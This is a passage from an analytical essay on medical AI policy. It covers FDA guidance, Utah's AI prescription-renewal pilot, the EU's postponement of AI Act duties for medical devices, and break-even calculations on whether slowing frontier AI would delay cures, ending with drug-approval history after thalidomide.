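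Faster approval may not speed up adoption much. Trang (2025), in *FDA approval for AI isn't working. What about medical licenses instead?*, reported that the FDA had approved over 1,000 devices that use AI by November 2025, but that the available data suggested few clinicians used them. Payment may matter more than approval. Landi (2026), in *At CTA event, federal health officials outline AI ambitions*, reported that the agency that runs the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid has made clinical AI a top priority. The FDA's policy could also change again without a vote in Congress, because it rests on guidance. Marty Makary, the commissioner who issued it, no longer leads the FDA, and Carter (2026), in *MAHA ally Sara Brenner to serve as acting FDA commissioner*, reported his latest successor's appointment on 1 December.

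### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah went further in January 2026, when it became the first state to let AI renew prescriptions without a doctor. Patients of the company Doctronic answer a chatbot's questions, and the system can then renew a medicine they already take. Stinson (2026), in *The FDA's Hands-Off Approach to Medical AI Is a Win*, gives the price as $4.

State and federal law do not technically allow AI to renew prescriptions without a doctor. Utah waived its own requirements, and the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). As safeguards, the state initially limited the pilot to about 190 common medicines and excluded painkillers, drugs for attention deficit disorder, and injections. It also required doctors to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system could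 act alone.

The initial evidence was thin. Doctronic told Utah's regulators that its system had chosen the same treatment as doctors in 99.2 per cent of 500 urgent-care cases. Those were the company's own figures, and urgent care is a different task from renewing a prescription. Agreement is also an incomplete measure of safety, because the harm depends on which cases the system and doctors disagree about. If the rate were the same for renewals, they would disagree about 800 in every 100,000.

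By July the state's medical board wanted the pilot halted (Constantin, 2026, *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*). Utah expanded its programme instead. By October it had added three more companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and two large health systems had joined (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). The new pilots extend to acne care and physical therapy after childbirth, and the state has brought in outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Using outside evaluators is better than relying on the companies' figures, but the expansion is not evidence that the first pilot was safe.

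### China's targets for hospitals

China's government promotes medical AI more directly. In late 2025 its National Health Commission and other agencies issued *Implementation Opinions on Promoting and Regulating the Application and Development of "AI + Healthcare"*. By 2030 they want nearly all primary-care clinics to have AI that helps with diagnosis and treatment, and larger hospitals generally to use AI to read scans and support clinical decisions. The plan also calls for shared medical datasets and specialised models.

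China's safeguards keep a doctor in charge. Its 2022 rules for online clinics required the treating doctor to write each prescription, banned AI from generating prescriptions automatically, and barred software from standing in for a doctor. Utah's pilot would have broken those rules. China's 2030 targets concern how many institutions use AI, so a hospital could count toward them without making any patient healthier. China would need trials like those in Sweden and Kenya to learn what patients gain from AI.

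### Whether countries compete over medical AI

American officials often present these policies as part of a contest. Makary said that the FDA's January changes would "promote innovation to keep America first". *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again*, a Washington Examiner opinion article from within the administration, linked healthcare AI to a goal of "global AI dominance". In September, Stinson (2026) took up President Trump's phrase in *If Whoever Wins AI Wins*, a column on the conservative website Townhall, and asked why the country was preventing AI from reaching its full potential in healthcare. According to the column's summary, slowing medical AI risks harm to patients.

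That warning may be right, but it does not depend on who wins, because one patient's gain does not reduce another's. Sweden's MASAI trial used software from a Dutch company, and Kenyan patients received advice from an American model. Stinson had made better arguments for the FDA's approach in a January column, citing cost, access and consumer choice.

Countries compete for the market in medical software. A clinic network that builds its records system around one company's model may be slow to switch, so a company that sells early can keep the customer. But FDA approval has little to do with whether a clinic in Nairobi may use GPT-4o. Approval can help a company sell in countries whose regulators rely on it, but looser American rules also make it easier for foreign companies to sell software in the United States, unless another law bars them.

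Medical data are not naturally a rival good, because two companies can train models on the same records. But a company can lose access when a hospital signs an exclusive contract with a competitor or a government stops records from leaving the country. China's plan for national datasets could give its companies access that foreign competitors lack, and American approval rules would do little to offset that advantage.

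These policies have plausible domestic explanations, and none of them looks like a response to a foreign government's actions. The FDA was answering complaints from industry and policymakers about artificial lists of options. *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026) reports that Utah's regulators want to relieve a severe shortage of clinicians. China wants better care in local clinics, and its rules on prescriptions were stricter than Utah's. Competition between American states is more plausible, because a company can take its pilot to whichever state will waive the rules, but the shortage of clinicians may be enough to explain the states' decisions too.

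### The case for slower approval

The strongest complaint about slow approval is that the deaths it causes go unnoticed. The advocacy group Free the People argues in *Health AI Exposes Regulatory Rot at the FDA* that when patients die waiting for a treatment, their deaths look like the result of disease, so regulators escape blame. This does bias regulators towards caution. But deaths caused by bad software can go unnoticed too. If a program wrongly reassures a clinician and the patient dies a month later, that death will also look like the result of disease, and without a comparison group nobody may ever connect it to the program's error.

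The MASAI results give a rough idea of the harm done by delaying a tool that works. At the trial's rates, a programme that screens a million women a year would find about 1,400 fewer cancers at screening and have about 210 more interval cancers if it went a year without AI. The change in interval cancers could be anywhere from about 320 fewer to 620 more. If the best estimate for AI Consult is correct, it prevents five treatment failures per 1,000 patients, so preventable failures would also accumulate quickly during a delay.

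Trials can be slow. MASAI took almost five years from its first participant to its final results. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, an analysis of its first 80,033 women left some doubt about whether AI found more cancers, so stopping early would have meant deciding on weaker evidence. Rare harms take even longer to detect, and Agweyu and colleagues warn that their trial was too small to establish that care with AI was as safe as care without it. Any loss of skill among doctors might not appear until they had used a tool for months, and by then a hospital could have reorganised its staff around the tool.

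But regulators do not have to keep a tool out of use while they wait. Penda gave AI Consult to a random half of its clinicians, so it could use the software and still have a comparison group. The 2026 trial then enrolled all its patients in under three months. The FDA could ask for a similar rollout before it lets new kinds of decision-support software spread without review. Utah could offer AI renewals to a random half of eligible patients and compare how many in each half end up in hospital.

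## The European Union's delay of its rules for medical AI

While the FDA was narrowing its review of medical software, the European Union already had a stricter law, the AI Act of 2024, which added duties for medical AI to the existing rules for medical devices. In 2026 the Union postponed those duties by a year, before any manufacturer had to meet them.

### What the AI Act required of medical devices

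The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because they have a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as screening job applicants. Others are high-risk because they are regulated products that an outside body must check before sale, or safety components of such products.

The AI Act treats most medical AI as high-risk because it is a regulated product. Under the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), all but the lowest-risk devices need approval from a notified body, an inspection organisation designated by a national government. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that this requirement covers most software that reads scans or supports clinical decisions, which makes that software automatically high-risk under the AI Act. A tool like Kenya's AI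 Consult, which could probably avoid FDA review, would probably be high-risk in Europe.

The manufacturer of a high-risk device must manage its risks, control the quality of the data used to train and test it, and keep technical documentation and automatic logs. The manufacturer must also explain the system to users, make human oversight possible, show that the system is accurate, robust and secure, and keep monitoring the device after it is sold. These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2027 to products, including medical devices.

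Much of the later dispute was about Annex I, whose two sections list the product laws that work together with the AI Act. The Act's duties apply directly to products covered by the laws in Section A, which include the MDR. Almost none of the Act applies directly to products covered by Section B, such as aircraft. Its requirements take effect for those products only when the Commission, the EU's executive, writes them into the relevant product law.

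### From the Draghi report to the Omnibus

In September 2024, a month after the Act entered into force, Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, delivered a report on European competitiveness requested by the Commission. He argued that Europe was falling behind the United States and China in advanced technology, partly because of its own regulation. A year later, in a speech in Brussels, he called for a pause in the AI Act's high-risk rules until their drawbacks were better understood. Powell and Jung (2026), in *Acceleration is not a strategy*, place his report early in a broader European shift from governing AI towards expanding it.

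Separately, on 23 October 2024 the European Parliament called on the Commission to propose urgent changes to the device rules. The call followed lobbying by manufacturers, and Citeline's *EU Regulatory Round-Up* credits that lobbying with changing Parliament's stance.

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a bill to simplify existing laws by amending them. The Commission called it "targeted simplification measures to ensure timely, smooth, and proportionate implementation", according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The bill would have delayed the high-risk duties. On 16 December the Commission went further for medical devices. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would revise the device rules themselves. It would also move them from Section A to Section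 B, in a short clause that CPME (2026), the association of European doctors, reproduces.

Without waiting for that second bill, Parliament voted on 26 March 2026 to use the Omnibus to abolish Section A, according to IPN's *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"*. This would have moved medical devices along with every other product on the list. The Council, which represents the national governments, wanted to keep both sets of rules in force. Talks failed in April, as SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports, but the two sides reached a deal on 7 May that adopted the Council's position on medical devices. The final law took effect on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied.

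### What changed for medical devices

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postpones the duties for medical devices but keeps nearly all of them.

| | AI Act of 2024 | After the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties for medical devices | From 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk duties for Annex III uses | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices in Annex I | Section A | Section A |
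| Machinery in Annex I | Section A | Section B |
| Duties that overlap with device law | Apply in full | Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 which ones to limit |
| AI features that only add convenience or efficiency | Could count as safety components | Do not count, unless their failure would endanger health |

The delay covers all the manufacturer's duties described above and those of the hospitals that use the devices. IPN points out that some medical devices may also fall under Annex III, in which case the rules could apply to them earlier, from December 2027.

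Only machinery moved to Section B. The Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028, so even there the aim is to keep the duties but apply them through the machinery rules.

The narrower definition of a safety component permanently takes some software features out of the high-risk category. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus provisional deal announced* gives the example of AI that supports clinical workflow in a medical device, provided its failure would not create a health risk. Software that looks for tumours would remain high-risk.

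The amendment also weakened a requirement, in force since February 2025, that companies and hospitals ensure staff who worked with AI understood it sufficiently. Now they must only "support the development" of that understanding, without having to guarantee a particular level. This could matter in clinics, since AI Consult's results in Kenya improved after Penda coached its staff.

For some devices, the delay will last much longer than a year. A model already on sale when the duties begin is exempt until its manufacturer significantly changes the design, and the manufacturer can keep selling new units. A scan reader that first goes on sale in early 2028 could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules indefinitely if its design doesn't change significantly. However, systems intended for public authorities, which might include some public hospitals, must comply by August 2030 in any case.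 The exemption spares hospitals from replacing working equipment, but it also gives manufacturers a reason to put off improving old products.

### The objections, and the reply that device law is enough

Health groups objected mostly to Parliament's plan to move devices to Section B. Health Action International, a campaign group, warned in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) that medical AI would keep its high-risk label but "no longer be subject to meaningful high-risk obligations". It thought that copying the AI Act's requirements into device law would not close the gap. CPME asked lawmakers to leave the existing frameworks alone and give companies more guidance instead, because "stability of EU legislation is necessary".

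The industry association MedTech Europe replied in *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* that patients already had this protection. A company that makes cancer-detection software must show under the MDR that the software is clinically valid, manage its safety throughout its life and monitor it after sale. The association argued that a separate procedure for the AI inside the software would repeat that work "without adding a single meaningful patient safety check".

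MedTech Europe is right that device law would still have covered these products, and it covers them during the delay too. A company cannot sell a new program for reading mammograms in 2027 without satisfying a notified body. But the association overstates the overlap. The AI Act specifically addresses bias, opaque behaviour and the quality of training data. A clinical study can show that a program works well on average but include too few patients from some group to reveal that it works badly for them. The Act's data rules would make manufacturers look for that problem earlier. Device inspectors can already ask about it, but the Act would require them to do so.

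In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) makes the opposite objection. She considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because the Union has only gained time. This is a fair description for medical devices, since a manufacturer that found the duties too heavy in 2025 will face almost the same ones in 2028 unless the Commission makes generous use of its power to limit overlaps.

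### Why the Union postponed the duties

Officials mainly blamed the delay on missing technical standards. The Act's requirements are general, and European standards bodies were supposed to turn them into specific tests for manufacturers to pass. In the amendment's preamble, EU lawmakers write that delays in the standards and in national authorities' preparations had produced "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected". The law firm A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that many people thought the original timetable unrealistic.

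The Commission's first proposal makes this reason more credible. It would have tied the start of the duties to a Commission decision that standards and other support were ready, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Act gets its first real haircut*. If the Commission had merely wanted weaker rules, it would have had less reason to propose this link. Parliament and the Council replaced the link with fixed dates, so the duties will begin in August 2028 even if the standards are late again. The Union had also delayed device rules for a similar reason in 2023, when it extended the MDR's deadlines because notified bodies could not certify devices fast enough, a reason that did not depend on a race in AI.

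Still, the Union was partly responsible for not being ready. The Commission can issue "common specifications" in place of missing standards, but the lawmakers list these among the documents that were late. The deadline for medical devices was also still 15 months away when negotiators agreed to move it, so postponing it was less urgent than postponing the deadline for the uses in Annex III.

Duplication between the two laws is a real problem, though the lawmakers are inconsistent about it. They write that the AI Act complements product laws "without duplicating them", yet in the same regulation they order the Commission to find duties that overlap. Delaying the rules does not remove the overlap, so duplication explains the new power to limit duties much better than it explains the extra year.

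Industry lobbying clearly had some influence. Chatham House cites a report that the digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than half in four years, to $175 million in 2025. But that figure covers far more than medical technology, and the device makers did not get what they most wanted. MedTech Europe's *Reaction to the provisional agreement on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) says the association argued from the beginning for AI requirements to be set by device law alone. It persuaded Parliament but not the Council.

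The evidence for pressure from Washington is weaker. Chatham House lists fear of an American backlash among the reasons for Europe's retreat from regulation, and officials would be unlikely to admit this motive. But the Omnibus did not postpone the Act's duties for general-purpose AI models, which had applied since August 2025 and fall mostly on American companies. If the aim had been to placate Washington, those duties would have been a more obvious choice to postpone than the rules for AI that reads medical scans.

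Officials did cite competition. When negotiators reached their deal, the Commission described the Omnibus in *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* as part of an agenda "to boost Europe's competitiveness". But that agenda extends well beyond AI. The Commission has put forward ten omnibus packages since February 2025, on subjects including agriculture, chemicals and defence, according to a Council statement, the EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*. The Commission proposed them in response to a general worry about slow growth and costly regulation across many industries, of which AI is one.

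The AI Act also handicaps European companies less than talk of a race suggests, because an American or Chinese manufacturer that sells a scan reader in Germany must meet the same duties as a German one. European companies may still suffer more, because they tend to depend on their home market and because small companies find fixed compliance costs harder to bear. This effect is plausible but indirect, and nobody in the dispute seems to have measured it for medical devices.

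The delay also fits poorly with a race in medical AI. The Commission made both its proposals before the FDA loosened its guidance in January 2026, so they were not a response to it. The Council resisted Parliament's plan for medical devices and joined Parliament in adding a new ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. It would have had little reason to do either if fear of falling behind had been decisive.

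Competition therefore probably explains why the Union was willing to reopen a law it had only just passed, but it explains little about the length of the delay or the treatment of medical devices. Late standards might well have forced a postponement anyway. The Union also postponed the duties when it was politically easiest, before they had begun, so patients lost no existing protection and few voters would have noticed. It left the rules for frontier models in place.

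### The revision of the device rules

The Commission's December 2025 bill is a better test of how far competition can weaken these rules, because late standards don't justify exempting medical devices permanently. One of the bill's stated aims is to make Europe's medical technology industry more competitive, according to the legislative briefing *Medical devices* (Open Legal Blog Archive, 2026). After losing the argument over the Omnibus, MedTech Europe called the bill "the critical vehicle" for its remaining concerns.

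Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *EU Commission MDR/IVDR includes changes to medical device software classification* that the bill would also change how the EU classifies medical software. Under the AI Act, a product is high-risk only if an outside body, called a notified body, must check it. If the new classes let more manufacturers certify their own software, that software would avoid both the notified body's check and the AI Act's high-risk duties.

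Parliament's health committee voted on the bill on 3 December 2026 and largely kept the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The same day, TÜV-Verband, which represents German inspection organisations, warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from such checks, but the warning suggests the committee kept the exemption for medical devices. To become law, the exemption needs the approval of the Council, which refused the same change in May.

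## The argument that slowing AI would delay cures

Many opponents of a slowdown care more about treatments that nobody has discovered yet than about the existing products covered by American and European rules on medical software. They expect more capable models to find those treatments, so they think a year of slower progress means deaths that faster progress would have prevented. The possible loss is far larger than any from delaying robotaxis or mammogram software, but also far less certain.

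### The case for speed

The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023) that any slowing of AI would lead to deaths, and that letting people die for lack of an AI that could have saved them was "a form of murder". Tristan Harris doubts this argument but explains its appeal in the Center for Humane Technology's *Why superintelligence won't cure cancer*. Cancer kills almost 10 million people a year, and it killed his mother in 2018. By this argument, if AI can cure cancer, anyone who slows AI, even because of serious risks, is in effect letting people die. Supporters of faster progress call these unseen victims the "invisible graveyard".

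In "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024), Dario Amodei imagined AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners, working as millions of cooperating copies. He predicted that such AI could fit a century of scientific progress into a decade and perhaps cut cancer deaths by 95 per cent. *The costs of caution* similarly argues that if humanity might cure cancer by 2200 without AI, there is a good chance of doing it much sooner with AI.

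The philosopher Nick Bostrom has worked out the argument in the most detail. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient with severe heart disease, and rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette. The operation may kill the patient, but without it the disease will. Without superintelligence, about 170,000 people die every day.

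His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Suppose people alive today have 40 years left on average. Suppose also that superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives people a longer expected life when

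(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means *x* < 97%

This limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit falls to 33 per cent. The limit is also irrelevant to most proposals for a slowdown, because delaying superintelligence by a year or two does not mean giving it up forever.

### A patient who would rather wait

Emma Pierson, an AI professor whom Amodei once mentored, hopes that more powerful AI will arrive late, even though she has more reason than most people to want a cure quickly. She is 35 and carries a mutation that gives women a one-in-four risk of breast cancer by age 40. In *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, published in The Atlantic in June 2026, she writes that surgeons had removed her ovaries a few weeks earlier.

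One reason is that Pierson doubts AI will cure cancer soon. AI does best where it can generate endless data and experiment freely, as in chess, mathematics and coding. Data on cancer come from biological experiments and clinical trials, which cannot run at the speed of a computer, and it would be unethical to experiment freely on patients. Pierson also thinks researchers have not yet made full use of existing AI. AlphaFold, a specialised system that predicts the structure of proteins, led to a Nobel Prize but has not yet transformed drug development.

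She also worries about the other effects of more powerful AI. If curing cancer were its only effect, she writes, she would cheer for its arrival. She gives the example of Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Anthropic feared that people might use the model to develop bioweapons, so at first the company blocked most basic questions about biology. It called the restriction temporary, but until it lifted the restriction, the new model was less useful for cancer research than its weaker predecessors. A more capable model may therefore reach cancer researchers late because it is more dangerous.

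Pierson's situation makes it hard to accuse her of ignoring patients, but she can't speak for all of them. Someone with months to live can't hope, as she can, to be alive when a slower cure arrives, and might reasonably choose differently.

### The break-even sum

The dispute is about how many deaths faster AI would prevent and how much a slower pace would reduce the danger from AI itself, two quantities that a short calculation can connect.

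About 62 million people die each year, and about 8.2 billion are alive. Let *f* be the fraction of those deaths that AI would prevent. A year's delay then costs *f* × 62 million lives. Let *r* be the amount by which the same delay reduces the risk that AI kills everyone. On average, that reduction saves *r* × 8.2 billion lives. The two are equal when

*r* = *f* × 62 million / 8.2 billion, or about *f* × 0.76 percentage points

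| What AI would prevent | *f* | Lives lost to a year's delay | Cut in extinction risk that breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| All deaths | 1 | 62 million | 0.76 points |
| Half of all deaths | 0.5 | 31 million | 0.38 points |
| 95% of cancer deaths | 0.15 | 9.5 million | 0.12 points |
| One death in a hundred | 0.01 | 620,000 | 0.008 points |

Even if AI would end death, delaying it by a year would prevent more deaths than it caused if the delay lowered the risk of extinction from 10 per cent to 9. If AI did only what Amodei hopes it will do for cancer, a much smaller reduction in that risk would be enough.

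Whether a reduction of that size is plausible depends mostly on how dangerous AI is to begin with. For someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent, a year of safety work would have to remove about 1 to 8 per cent of that risk to justify the delay. For someone who puts it at 0.1 per cent, even removing all of the risk would not justify the delay in any of the first three rows. People who disagree about slowing AI may therefore place the same value on cures.

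This calculation, like the higher estimate for road deaths, assumes that the delay makes every later cure arrive a full year late. A slowdown would have to last more than a year to have that effect, and two years if progress continued at half speed.

Counting years of life instead of lives makes delay easier to justify if AI brings only ordinary cures, because most people who die of disease are old. If a cure gives each of them ten more years, while extinction takes 40 years from the average person, the break-even figures fall to a quarter of those in the table. If everyone could live for 1,400 years, as Bostrom supposes, the figures return to their original level, because a person who dies during the delay loses as much as one who dies in the catastrophe.

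### How long Bostrom would wait

Bostrom also calculates the best length of delay. His answer is usually to launch as soon as possible if the initial risk is low, and to wait less than ten years if it is higher. Long delays are least worthwhile when safety research is very fast, because the risk soon falls anyway, or very slow, because waiting does little to reduce it. He often favours developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, whereas Amodei now wants to slow the improvement of the models themselves.

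Bostrom's delays are probably too short, because his basic model gives everyone the same chance of dying each year. With an average of 40 years of life left, that chance must be one in 40, or 2.5 per cent, but only 0.76 per cent of people die each year because the world's population is fairly young.

The death rate used greatly affects how long a delay is worthwhile. Suppose the risk of extinction starts at 20 per cent and each year of safety work removes a tenth of what remains, so the first year removes two points. With a death rate of 2.5 per cent, waiting would be worthwhile for several months at most. With a rate of 0.76 per cent, it would be worthwhile for most of a decade, even if AI would prevent every death. The gap between the two rates narrows over longer delays, as the people alive today grow older.

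### If future generations count

Extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have been born later. If that means 100 billion people, the break-even reduction falls from *f* × 0.76 points to about *f* × 0.06 points. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom argued that if humanity could eventually settle other star systems, every year of delay would forgo an enormous number of possible lives. Extinction would forgo all of them, so he concluded that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

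Nick Bostrom's 2026 paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* favours more speed mainly because he chose to count only people who are alive today. He introduced the forum version with a warning that judging the best timing overall would mean considering other important factors too. It is therefore a mistake to cite the paper as his overall view on whether humanity should hurry.

*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* disputes the step from 2003. It argues that if AI systems replaced humanity, this would be a disaster for the eight billion people alive, but intelligent life from Earth could still spread across the universe. On that view, the break-even figure goes back up to *f* × 0.76 points. This reply works only if the lives of the AI systems would be worth about as much as the human lives they displaced, and nobody knows whether they would.

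Individuals may also accept more risk for themselves than would be right for humanity. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more. An ageing leader with little to lose might accept a risk that a 20-year-old would refuse. Haggstrom, however, writes in *Full speed ahead* at 58 that the race to superintelligence threatens his chances of reaching 65, and he calls the case for accelerating it abhorrent.

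### If delay does not make AI safer

If slowing AI does nothing to reduce the danger, *r* is zero and the delay causes deaths for no benefit, however small *f* is. Amodei takes this objection seriously. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous AI. Today's models are capable enough to study, and he believes another year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

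Bostrom warns that a badly implemented pause might do more harm than good. If careful companies slowed down and careless ones did not, for example, delay could increase the danger, making *r* negative. Supporters of a slowdown therefore have to explain who would slow down and what researchers would do with the time.

### Whether cures are waiting for better models

A slowdown affects only the cures that depend on frontier progress, so *f* should exclude those that would arrive on the same date anyway. One of the most advanced drugs from AI is rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and is often fatal. On 9 September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that it had given the drug to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large final test before approval. The company calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI.

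Insilico used specialised AI to choose a target protein and design a molecule that blocks it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that it took roughly 18 months to go from finding the protein to choosing a candidate drug. This usually takes three to five years, according to *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI*.

Insilico then tested the drug's safety in 78 healthy people before it ran a trial in 71 patients, measuring how much air they could forcibly breathe out. Over 12 weeks, this rose by an average of 98 millilitres among patients taking 60 milligrams once a day and fell by an average of 20 millilitres among those taking a placebo, Respiratory Therapy reports. The result is promising, but each group was small because the company split the 71 patients among several doses and a placebo. In the Phase 3 trial,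 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres will take either the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks, according to GeneOnline.

AI may have saved Insilico two or three years before human testing began, but it cannot shorten a trial that has to follow patients for 52 weeks to see what a drug does. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, gives seven years as the typical time a new drug spends in human trials. At that rate, a drug discovered in 2030 would reach patients in about 2037, which is a good reason to doubt that AI will cure most diseases within ten years.

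Pointing out that clinical trials are slow is a weaker reply to the argument that slowing AI would delay cures. If researchers discover a drug a year later and testing still takes seven years, patients get it a year later. The delay is harmless only if the drug would have had to wait that year for something else anyway.

There is some evidence of such a queue. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. About 44 per cent said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as physical experiments or data collection. These scientists already have more ideas than they can test, so a better model that only gave them more ideas would not help much.

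The survey has limits. Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the researchers recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted heavy users of AI. The scientists also worked in many fields besides medicine. Codreanu told Gamble (2026) in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* that the study did not examine the quality of the hypotheses waiting to be tested. If most of them are poor, a model that produced a few excellent ones could still lead to cures sooner.

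Studies by two other AI companies also suggest that the benefits are uneven. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) reports that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's research messages to ChatGPT, although 98 per cent of the scientists who answered its survey expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. For Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), economists analysed 207,000 research sessions and modelled how AI might increase scientific output. In their scenarios, which they do not present as forecasts, current models could roughly double output in statistics and computer science, and AI that automated every non-physical step could raise it as much as 16-fold. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that laboratory work limits the gains in biology and chemistry.

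Google, OpenAI and Anthropic sell these models and so have an interest in large estimates of what AI can do for science, which makes their findings about bottlenecks more credible. The gap between a twofold and a 16-fold increase is also a reason to expect better models to matter a great deal in fields where researchers can do all their work on a computer.

Better models might also shorten the queue for experiments by helping researchers choose what to test. Codreanu is optimistic about this, and Pfizer's chief scientific officer, Chris Boshoff, hopes to double the number of promising drugs that the company can successfully test in late-stage trials. If a model could reliably predict which drugs would fail, companies would waste fewer years and less of patients' time on them. This seems the most credible way for frontier progress to bring cures sooner, but there is little evidence of it yet.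 Boshoff says AI is already helping, though gradually. Isomorphic Labs, Google's drug-discovery company, raised $5 billion in November 2026 but has not begun a human trial.

### Which life-saving uses need frontier AI

Most of the life-saving uses with good evidence behind them do not depend on the next frontier model.

| Use | Kind of AI | Likely effect of slower frontier progress |
|---|---|---|
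| Robotaxis | Specialised for driving | Small and indirect |
| Reading mammograms | Specialised for medical images | Small and indirect |
| Rentosertib | Specialised for drug discovery | None on the current trial |
| Advice to clinicians in Kenya | General model from 2024 | Small while clinicians ignore much of the advice |
| Research to cure most major diseases | General models beyond today's | Possibly large |

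Waymo's cars already have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and Swedish radiologists find more cancers with AI than without it. The number of cars and clinics using these systems now limits the benefits. Politicians who cite robotaxis or cancer screening as reasons not to slow frontier AI are therefore citing benefits that a slowdown would mostly not affect.

General models do help medical research indirectly, because they work well with specialised ones. Codreanu and colleagues found that scientists use general models mainly for analysis, coding and writing, and specialised ones for predictions and data in their own fields. A better coding assistant may speed up work on a model that reads medical scans. But scientists would keep the assistants they already have during a slowdown. Pierson's students can already describe an analysis of medical data in plain English and have AI write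 the code.

The Kenyan tool is a harder case. GPT-4o was among the most capable models when OpenAI released it in 2024, and a year later clinicians in Nairobi were using it for advice. If frontier progress slows now, clinics may have weaker or more expensive tools in 2028 than they otherwise would. It is unclear how much that would harm patients, since neither Kenyan trial showed that patients recovered better with the tool.

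The cures that Amodei has in mind may depend on models more capable than today's, but companies can still choose what to do with the models they have. Thayer (2026), in *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer*, opposes a slowdown and wants companies to use AI to cure cancer instead of to improve AI itself. His proposal is more compatible with a slowdown than his title suggests, because a company that did less work on its next model could use some of the computing power it saved to run its current ones on cancer research.

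## Drug approval and aircraft certification: slow rules that rival countries kept

Every new drug, including any that AI helps to discover, needs a regulator's approval, and so does every new airliner. Companies in both industries have competed across borders for decades, under rules that can add years to a product's development. These rules show that competition does not always lead governments to abandon caution. Governments have relaxed them at times, but they still require proof before sale, even though dropping that requirement could have helped their own companies.

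### Thalidomide and the law of 1962

In September 1960, Richardson-Merrell asked the FDA to approve thalidomide, a German sedative that pregnant women took for morning sickness. Canada and 20 European and African countries had already approved it, according to Clarke's *50 Years Ago*. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application, found the evidence of safety unreliable and kept asking for more. About a year later, researchers in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects, the FDA recounts. *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* puts the worldwide total at more than 10,000 cases. The United States had only 17, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026), although some 20,000 Americans had taken the drug in an unregulated trial.

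Kelsey kept thalidomide off the market under a 1938 law that already required proof of safety. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings since 1959 on a different complaint, that companies charged high prices for new drugs that might not work. Thalidomide gave his cause the public support it had lacked. The 1962 amendments required companies to prove that their drugs worked, put human trials under the FDA's supervision, and ended the rule that a drug was approved automatically if the agency missed its deadline.

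The United States also benefited from other countries' haste. Gieringer (1985), in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, points out that 13 of 22 later animal experiments failed to reveal thalidomide's effects, so more laboratory tests might have led the FDA to approve it. The decisive evidence came from birth defects in Europe. A country that waits can learn from the mistakes of countries that move first, an advantage that people who warn about falling behind rarely mention.

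### The drug lag

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the 1962 law did patients more harm than good. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical compounds a year as drugs in the twelve years to 1962, and 16.1 a year in the next eight. Using earlier data on prescriptions and spending on doctors, Peltzman predicted that companies would have introduced about 41 a year without the law, so he blamed it for the entire fall.

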